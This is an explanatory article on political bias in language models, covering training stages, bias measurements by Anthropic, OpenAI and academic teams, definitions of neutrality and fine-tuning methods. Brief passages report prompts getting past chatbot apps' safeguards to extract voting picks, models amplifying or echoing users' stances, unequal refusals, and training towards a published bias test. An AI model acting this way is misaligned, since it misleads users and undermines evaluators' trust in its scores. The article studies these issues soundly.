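# Reducing political bias in language models: the techniques, their costs, and whether neutrality is coherent

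## Political bias in language models and where it can be changed

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and people use them to follow the news, draft essays and letters, and ask about elections. Political bias in a language model is a systematic tendency to favour one political side in the positions it states, in the way it words them, or in the requests it helps with. The tendency has to appear across many answers, not just one.

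Developers who want to reduce this bias can train a model further, alter its internal computations while it generates text, have it decline to give opinions, or instruct it to present several sides. These techniques apply at different stages of a model's training and use.

### How developers build a model, and where each technique acts

The first stage is pretraining. The developer assembles a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which reproduces the grammar, facts and opinions of its source text but only continues the text it is given. If that text is a question about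 gun control, the model may well produce three more questions or an internet forum argument instead of an answer.

Instruction tuning trains the base model to answer questions. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers that the model should imitate. The model also tends to copy how the examples handle moral questions, such as whether they survey several views or give a verdict. A developer can therefore shift a model's politics at this stage by choosing different examples.

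The developer next trains the model on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the chatbot on the marked pairs. A developer can also use a grader, a language model that scores answers against a written rubric, and include equal treatment of political sides in the rubric.

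After training has fixed the weights, the developer can still change the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's first message. The prompt can instruct the model to give both sides or to keep opinions out of its answers. Editing it takes almost no effort, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it. Developers can also train both behaviors into the weights.

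The last point at which bias can be changed is generation, when the model writes. The model turns every token of the conversation so far into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones, drawing on the surrounding tokens. These intermediate vectors are called activations, and the model computes them anew for each text using weights that stay the same. The model then uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can look for a direction in that space that separates left-coded from right-coded text. Activation steering shifts the activations along such a direction while the model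 writes, without changing the weights.

A developer could in principle rebalance the pretraining text, but that means training a new model from the start. Most work on political bias concerns the later stages.

### Overt lean, covert bias and unequal refusal

Overt lean is bias in the positions a model states or chooses when asked. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports an April 2023 test in which ChatGPT was told to reply to a series of statements with only "Support" or "Not support". It supported the statement that single-payer healthcare would benefit society and did not support the opposite statement. Testing both versions of a statement matters because ChatGPT answered "Not support" both to the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the claim that it would be bad policy. A tester who had tried only one of the two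 would have wrongly recorded a position.

A model can show covert bias without stating a position, through its framing, hedging, depth or willingness to help. The same researchers asked ChatGPT, in separate queries, whether Joe Biden and Donald Trump were good presidents. Both replies began by claiming to be neutral, but only the reply about Biden went on to list several of his "notable accomplishments". Someone scoring only stated positions would have rated the two replies equally neutral.

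Unequal refusal, in which a model does a task for one side but declines the matching task for the other, is the crudest kind of covert bias. In mid-April 2023 the Brookings researchers confirmed a claim circulating on Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but not about Trump. When they tried again in early May, it wrote the Trump poem too. Unequal refusal is worth treating separately from other covert bias, partly because refusals are easy to count and partly because one remedy for overt lean is to make the model decline, which replaces the overt bias with a covert one if it declines more often for one side.

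### How models lean

Early studies of ChatGPT mostly put it left of centre. A January 2023 preprint from Munich and Hamburg, quoted in the Brookings commentary, described a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Other companies' models showed a similar pattern. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven openly available models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement quiz that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. They ran it in 14 languages with 11 wordings of the prompt. Within each model family, the larger versions scored further towards the libertarian left. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian shifted less or differently, so a model may not have a single lean to correct.

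The two main explanations for political bias in language models are the pretraining text and the people who rate answers in preference training, whose views shape what counts as a better answer. The Brookings researchers pointed out that text crawled from the internet made up 60% of the training mix of GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and that any such collection will include some slanted sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the raters' bias was the one he was "most nervous about". According to Gurgurov and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that, on 1,498 US opinion questions, base models leaned conservative and models trained with human feedback had moved left. This supports the second explanation and shows that, in models of that generation, at least part of the lean came from the later stages of training. It is harder to tell which stage explains the effect of model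 size, because Gurgurov and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, and a large model may differ from a smaller one in the same family in its tuning as well as its size. Some researchers also suspect that training for truthfulness itself moves a model to the left.

Recent American tests still find that most models lean left, though companies' models differ widely. In 2026 the Washington Post asked the leading chatbots about contested policy questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Anthropic's Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of answers and both sides in the rest. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that Grok, from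 Elon Musk's xAI, argued only the left's side in 40% of answers, both sides in 27% and only the right's in 33%. Grok would therefore look close to the centre on average, even though 73% of its answers argued a single side. Models differ more sharply when they are forced to choose. In a study described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, a Grok model picked Republicans in 92% of its answers about US races and an OpenAI model picked Democrats in 97%.

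The largest recent study reached different results. Before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology tested six models on the kind of writing that users ask for (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). The team took 97 policy proposals from popular Swedish voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and added ten of its own. It combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption, and wrote three versions of each request, presenting the proposal neutrally, as a good idea or as a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable.

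A grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. The team converted the steps to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged a model's scores on the neutral prompts for each proposal. They then compared these averages with the positions of the eight parliamentary parties, which the questionnaires code as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap over the 97 proposals:

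D = (1/97) × Σ |b − p|

where b is the model's average score on a proposal and p is the party's position.

All six models were numerically closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But the gaps between parties were small, and none remained statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of comparisons. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, quotes Bruinsma as saying the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape". The GPT model behind ChatGPT took a position least often, producing mainly neutral or balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals.

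Grok's answers differed markedly from those of the other five models on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.216, while the others averaged −0.034. Its answers opposed a third legal gender (−0.459), which the others' answers supported on average (+0.827), and they supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act more strongly than the others' did (+1.922 against +0.789).

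Those last figures also affect what can be concluded from a model's position in the middle. The other five models favoured both a third legal gender and repeal of the existing gender law, two proposals that pull in opposite directions. This looks more like a tendency to go along with the proposal in the prompt than a political position, and no model argued mainly against any neutrally worded proposal. The distance measure would also make a perfectly balanced model appear closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. Such a model would score zero on every proposal, so its distance from each party would equal the average strength of that party's positions. Bruinsma and colleagues are careful not to claim that any model is aligned with the Social Democrats, and they had not yet finished checking the grader's labels against human coders. The finding about Grok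 is better supported than the finding about the middle, because Grok moved in the conservative direction on proposals with opposite wording.

Results for Sweden and the United States may differ partly because the political centre lies in different places. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar American test, and suggest that Swedish politics sits further left on matters such as taxation and welfare. The type of question also matters. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reported in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* that when researchers in Denmark asked chatbots directly whom to vote for, all the most popular ones tended to favour certain parties.

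### Who asks for neutrality

Developers have a commercial reason to reduce bias, since a chatbot that half the electorate distrusts has a smaller market. They also face political pressure. In November 2025 Anthropic published its aims for "political even-handedness", under which Claude should treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis. The system prompt told the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to use neutral terms, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*. On Anthropic's own test Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Grok 4 scored 96%. Grok's score is consistent with the Swedish result, because a model can argue either side on request and still lean when the prompt names no side. When the Swedish prompts asked for an argument in a given direction, Grok complied about as readily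 as the other models, for and against. The Swedish team also tested a later version of Grok.

The US government's demand is more formal. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers only the models that federal agencies buy, and agencies may buy only those that developers have built according to two principles:

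- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

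The only dogma the order names belongs to one side of American politics, and its examples of failure lean toward the same side, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The second principle prohibits only the intentional encoding of ideological judgments, so a lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text would seem not to violate it. A vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

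The guidance for agencies followed on December 11, 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, restated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 11, 2026. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

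Both documents were still in force in October 2026, but federal buyers were applying them unevenly. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause effective October 19 that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks instead for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause keeps the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon was stricter. The next day, its purchasing chief called compliance mandatory and issued template contract language, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice of a suspect output.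 Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance sets a passing score or defines the political centre. The vendor chooses its own bias test and gives the agency the result and the method if asked.

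## Choosing what counts as neutral and how to test for it

A vendor that has to show a federal agency a bias test must first decide what an unbiased answer looks like. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which introduced the company's test, says that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Some answers that pass under a developer's chosen definition will fail under another.

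### Six possible targets

The simplest target is the midpoint between two parties. If one party's position on an issue is a and the other's is b, the centre is

c = (a + b) / 2

A developer can work out the midpoint between parties from their published manifestos, without asking voters. With more than two parties, someone has to decide which ones count. A party may also already be in the middle, or claim to be. The headline of Dagens PS's *Forskare*, a Swedish news report on the Chalmers study of six models, called the chatbots Centre Party supporters, although the study did not find that they supported any party.

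A developer can instead use the median of a reference population, the group whose views fix where the centre lies. If n people want the values v₁ to vₙ, the centre is the value with half of them on either side:

c = median(v₁, …, vₙ)

The democratic argument for using the median is that no alternative can beat it in a head-to-head majority vote, provided everyone prefers options closer to their own position. People at or above the median prefer it to any lower figure, and they make up at least half of the total. The same is true of people at or below the median when the alternative is higher. But the developer still has to choose the population, and all adults, registered voters and a citizens' assembly that has heard evidence may have different medians. The developer also has to take the median issue by issue, and the resulting set of positions may be one that hardly any voter holds.

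A government can also set the reference point. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* interprets the definition of bias in President Trump's order on federal AI purchases as pointing to the government's own position on contested issues such as diversity programmes.

Equal treatment when the sides swap requires no centre at all. The developer writes paired prompts, two requests identical except that they come from, or concern, opposing political sides, and compares the answers. If q(x) is a score for the quality of the answer to request x, the target for every pair is

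q(x from the left) ≈ q(x from the right)

This is neutrality of treatment, which means applying the same rules to both sides whatever the result. The hard part is defining q. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan et al., 2026) scores tone and helpfulness separately, so a difference in tone is still detected when a model helps both sides equally.

A developer can also aim for answers in which the model gives no opinion of its own. This standard is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it doesn't address covert bias in framing and the choice of facts, as in ChatGPT's replies about Biden and Trump.

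Covering all reasonable views is more demanding. The answer must present each one without endorsing any, and somebody must decide which views are reasonable and how much room each gets.

Finally, a developer can aim for answers that supporters of both parties see as fair. Researchers test this by asking supporters of each party which way the answers slant, as a Stanford team did with Americans. If zero means no slant, each group's average rating should be close to zero. Averaging the two groups' ratings together can hide a problem, because if each group thinks an answer favours the other side by one point, the result is zero even though both see a slant.

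In practice developers mix these targets. Anthropic's published aims are for Claude to avoid unsolicited opinions, to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and, when asked, to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their holders would recognise, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test. These aims can conflict, since a user who asks for the best case for one side may not want the other side in the same essay. They apply only to Anthropic's own platforms, and customers who build products on Claude through its application programming interface (API) can set it up to reflect their own values.

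### An invented example: the top rate of income tax

In a hypothetical country, the top rate of income tax is 37%. One of the two main parties wants to raise it to 50%, the other wants to cut it to 30%, and a third party wants 10%. The median voter wants 44%. A user asks a chatbot what a fair top rate would be.

| Rule for finding the centre | Centre |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two main parties, (50 + 30) / 2 | 40% |
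| Median voter | 44% |
| Present rate | 37% |
| Midpoint of the full range, (50 + 10) / 2 | 30% |

A model that answers "40%" is exactly at the centre if the two main parties define the centre. It leans towards low taxes by four points compared with the median voter, and towards high taxes by three points compared with the present rate. Including the third party moves the centre to 30%, which is the platform of one of the two main parties.

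The four rules also respond to different events. If the party that wants 30% changes its demand to 20%, the midpoint between the main parties falls to 35%, even though no voter has changed their mind. A party can therefore move the midpoint towards its own position by becoming more extreme. The median changes only when voters' views change. The present rate changes whenever parliament changes it, and treating it as neutral favours people who are content with it.

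The remaining targets do not specify a tax rate. Under equal treatment, the model writes as good a case for 50% as for 30%, and the test leaves out the party that favors 10% unless someone writes prompts for it. A model with no opinions declines to name a rate. For a model that covers all reasonable views, someone has to decide whether 10% is reasonable. Perceived fairness depends on how supporters of the two main parties react to the wording of the answer, which nobody can calculate from the tax rates.

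### Eight approximations of neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that full neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer (the output level), three to one system's behaviour across all its answers (the system level) and one to all the AI systems in use (the ecosystem level). The team rates each for utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (the user's control over what information they get).

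In the table, M(x) is the system's answer to input x, y* is the answer the user would prefer, and k is a threshold. K and L are two sets of background data about the user, such as location. A particular bias is labeled i, b(i) describes that bias for one answer, and B(i) describes it for a whole system.

| Approximation | Level | What happens | Formal version | Rated as lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
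| Refusal | Output | The model declines to answer | M(x) = ∅ | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | Output | It gives a related reply that does not answer the question | distance(M(x), y*) > k | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | Output | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Output | It gives a biased answer with a label | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | Safety, fairness |
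| Uniform neutrality | System | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | M(x; K) ≈ M(x; L) | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | System | It mirrors each user's own politics | A user with bias j gets system Mⱼ | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | System | The developer publishes the system's biases | Mᵢ together with B(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Ecosystem | Users can choose among differently biased systems | Variance of M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x) > k | Safety, clarity |

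These ratings are the team's own judgements, and none of the eight approximations has all five characteristics. Refusal is clear and treats every view alike, but it frustrates users and could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Unequal refusal also biases the system as a whole. Avoidance gives the user a little more information. A model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply with the ages of the pupils they serve. If it gave the current share of spending instead, some users would read the figure as an endorsement. In the invented example, a reply that the top rate is now 37% carries the same risk.

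Reasonable pluralism gives users the most material, but it makes answers long and leads to disputes about which views qualify. It can also create false balance by presenting claims as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. Output transparency warns users about bias without removing it. Fisher and colleagues knew of no classifier built to detect political bias, and they caution that a model asked to analyse its own bias might amplify it.

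Uniform neutrality is the closest to the paired-prompt idea and lacks only one of the five characteristics. A user in a conservative state who asks where to register to vote should get as informative an answer as a user in a liberal state, and answers about Trump and Obama should be similar in sentiment. Fisher and colleagues admit that individual answers can still be biased. A system that gave every user the same left-leaning essay would satisfy the formula. Reflective neutrality instead adapts the system to each user, for example by training a small set of additional weights for them. This gives users what they want but risks hardening their existing beliefs.

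For system transparency, the team proposes a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down a model's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social policy, and list their likely sources. The team cites evidence that biased models influence users' political decisions even when users know about the bias. Neutrality through diversity depends on such disclosure, because users cannot balance one system's slant with another's unless they know both. It also requires systems with different leanings, and in 2025 most leaned the same way.

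A developer can choose among the output-level techniques with a fixed decision tree or by letting users vote for the answers they prefer. The tree is easy to inspect and works well for a question such as "Where can I vote?", but it works badly for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", which some people would class as factual and others as political. Voting adapts better to such cases but tends to favour the majority.

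Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques four models from 2024 and early 2025 were using. They wrote or collected US-centred questions, decided which technique suited each kind, and used GPT-4o to label the models' answers. On 3,000 opinion prompts, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time even on questions drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, where the team wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o, the model that did the labelling, was also the one that best matched the team's preferences. When two people checked 15 outputs from each set of questions, the agreement rate was 75%.

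### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025 with its data and grading instructions, puts equal treatment into practice in four steps.

1. Anthropic assembled 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing ideological sides. There are nine types of task, and the requests include persuasive essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and questions about what the model would support.
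2. The model under test answers each prompt on its own, with no earlier conversation.
3. A grader, in the main analysis Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and rates them.
4. Anthropic averages the ratings over all pairs, giving each pair the same weight.

The grader's main criterion is even-handedness, which means that both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair of answers with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The grader also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, through caveats or a direct account of the other side, and whether the model refused.

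| Model (2025) | Even-handedness | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because Claude had a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none. Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably change the results.

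On the other criteria, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never did. Acknowledging opposing views more often is not clearly better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it full of caveats.

The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favours, because a pair counts against the model whichever side got the worse answer. A model that gave worse answers to the left in half the pairs and to the right in the other half would score as badly as one that always gave worse answers to the right, though only the second consistently favours one side. GPT-5's 89% therefore measures how often it treated the two sides equally, and a developer who wanted to correct a lean would still have to count the failures by side.

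Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against other models. On whether a pair was even-handed, it agreed with Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 92% is only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Anthropic also compared the overall even-handedness scores that the graders gave the models. The correlation was above 0.99 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

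The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4 on a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer politely said the issue was complex but never did the task, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as failing. Both graders used the same rubric, so its wording had not settled what equal treatment means.

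There is less evidence on human agreement. Anthropic reports that a similar exercise with human graders produced only 85% agreement, and concludes that models are more consistent than people. The figure appears to measure how often people agreed with each other, so it does not show how often Claude's ratings match a person's. Two language models may also agree because they make the same mistake.

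Later Claude models score higher on the same 1,350 pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, reported better even-handedness than for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from requests to argue for a position, where Opus 4.8 had more often written a fuller essay for one side or added disclaimers to only one. On Anthropic's consumer site, the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views rose from 59.5% to 75.8%.

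In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The number of uneven prompt pairs fell from about 69 to about 23, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from humorous stories and requests to convince the user of something. On October 14, Anthropic reported scores of 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site. At that level, the test can still show when a model gets worse, but it can hardly rank the good ones.

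### OpenAI's five-axis test

OpenAI designed its test to reflect how people use ChatGPT, including the slant they often bring to their questions. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts. Each of 100 topics has five, written from charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative standpoints. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is "being invaded".

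OpenAI then created reference answers to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. It used these answers to write the rubric and to check the grader, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. For each response, the grader lists the problems it finds on five axes, scores every axis and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The axes are:

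- user invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond factual disagreement, for instance by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes
- user escalation: repeating and amplifying the political stance in the prompt
- personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage: stressing one legitimate perspective or leaving others out when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer
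- political refusals: declining a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec

The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, a drop that would take GPT-4o's score to about 0.075. Even the reference answers do not score zero, so some of the remaining score reflects the strictness of the rubric.

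Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, and emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Refusals and dismissals of the user were rare. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including recipes and code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

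Charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. The models may go along more readily with the left, or the difference may come from the prompts, which are not mirror images. The mildly liberal prompt about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing it, which is a question about opponents' motives, while its conservative counterpart asks about the costs of an open border. A set of true mirror pairs would separate the two explanations.

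OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also count different things as bias. A model that amplified whatever stance its user expressed would score badly on OpenAI's escalation axis, even if it favored neither side. The same model could score well on Anthropic's test if it amplified both sides equally.

### What a good score leaves open

A model can help both sides equally and still lean when it has to choose, as Grok and an OpenAI model did in the October 2026 election study. According to IBTimes UK, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked the models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races. The consumer versions of both chatbots at first declined to answer the same question.

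OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same picks. More importantly, he found that before choosing, ChatGPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok more often looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. ChatGPT also searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents. Such bias could shape an answer even if it recommends nobody, and OpenAI's five-axis test would miss it because the company excluded behaviour tied to web search.

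Forcing a choice also causes problems, as researchers have found with multiple-choice political quizzes. Early work on language models usually used the Political Compass Test. Röttger and colleagues (2024) used it as a case study in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and showed that a model's answers shift with the wording of the question and with how the researcher demands a choice. The test's statements, which include 18 on personal social values and 14 on the economy, each have four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A model that would otherwise give both sides must pick one or break the format, and the researcher has to decide how to handle answers that break it.

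A score near the centre of such a quiz is also ambiguous, because random answers cancel out and land there too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that the smallest models often score near the centre because they respond only weakly to the content of the statements. It also found that models told to play a centrist answered much as they did with no instruction. The models may be centrist by default, or their portrayal of a centrist may reflect their usual answers.

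Anthropic's test also covers only one reply to one short prompt, so it could miss a lean that emerges only after several exchanges. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses role-play over several turns, and judge models infer political values from how the tested model handles each scenario. To check whether wording affects the scores, it rewrites each scenario with the same actors, stakes and decisions and measures how much they change.

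Both companies' tests also centre on American politics. OpenAI says early results suggest its five axes apply in other regions, and Anthropic did not assess international politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent conflict scenarios that differed in the countries involved. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. The highest rate among the other models was 2.8%. Leaving out refusals and rejected premises substantially reduced the Qwen models' bias scores, so much of their unequal treatment was in whether they engaged with the scenario.

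Where there are many parties, pairs are too few. *Polistemics* (2026) scores how well a model handles information about each German and Dutch party and reports the spread:

spread = highest party's score − lowest party's score

With good information, German parties scored between 94% and 99%. The gaps between parties grew when the information was missing, vague or contradictory. The average gap was 4.7 percentage points for a GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. In the worst case, the left-wing party Die Linke scored 28 points below the rest with Qwen. Most of the gap came from misreported sources and misplaced confidence, and the questions about impartiality contributed little. A test for slanted language alone would miss a model that is less accurate about one party.

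Finally, the developers are grading their own models. Claude graded Claude, and GPT-5 graded GPT-5 against a standard that OpenAI had written. The scores aren't necessarily wrong, and Anthropic's grader put Gemini and Grok above Claude. But a developer that sets the definition, the prompts and the pass mark can end up measuring how well a model follows the developer's preferred style. Anthropic describes its criteria as a compromise, because a stricter rubric would fail almost every model and a looser one would miss subtle bias, so a 95% score depends on how strict the company made its rubric.

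Publishing a test lets outsiders check it, but it also lets developers train towards it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 pairs of prompts from the categories and task types in Anthropic's data set, used them in an experiment on making a model more even-handed, and measured the outcome with Anthropic's method. Although the paper is open about this and the prompts were new, a model trained on questions very similar to the test's may score well on the test without treating the two sides equally elsewhere.

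Independent reruns are the obvious remedy, but those done so far are small. The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 mirror-image pairs it had designed through two of the new Claude models and two models from other companies. A grader from outside Anthropic judged the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

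## Fine-tuning on chosen political examples

Once a developer has settled on a target and a test, the most direct way to change the model's weights is to collect answers of the desired kind and train the model further on them. This takes little data and money, and it can shift the model left or right.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a set of prompts and an example answer to each. The answers can come from people, published text or another model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a version in which models write the answers. The developer gathers several candidate answers to each political question, some written under extra instructions to elicit a particular kind of answer. The developer keeps one answer per question, using a coefficient that sets how much political lean counts in the choice. The developer leaves the extra instructions out of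 the training data so the model learns to give such answers to the plain question. Each setting of the coefficient produces a separate model.

The training software then minimises a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the example answers:

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the example answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1.

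The training loss has no political term. It is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of answers in its examples, so a developer who wants balanced answers has to supply examples that are each balanced, rather than a mix of slanted ones. If half the example answers to a question argue for gun control and half argue against it, a perfectly trained model will always write a one-sided essay, for gun control about half the time and against it the other half. Like Grok in the Washington Post's test, it would look centrist only on average.

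### Direct preference optimisation

DPO needs two answers to each prompt, one marked better. Its loss is

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt, y_w the answer marked better and y_l the answer marked worse.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the same answer.
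- β is a constant that controls how far the model drifts from the frozen copy. A higher value keeps it closer.
- r is the implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable.
- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the data set.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the rewards become +0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls to 0.63.

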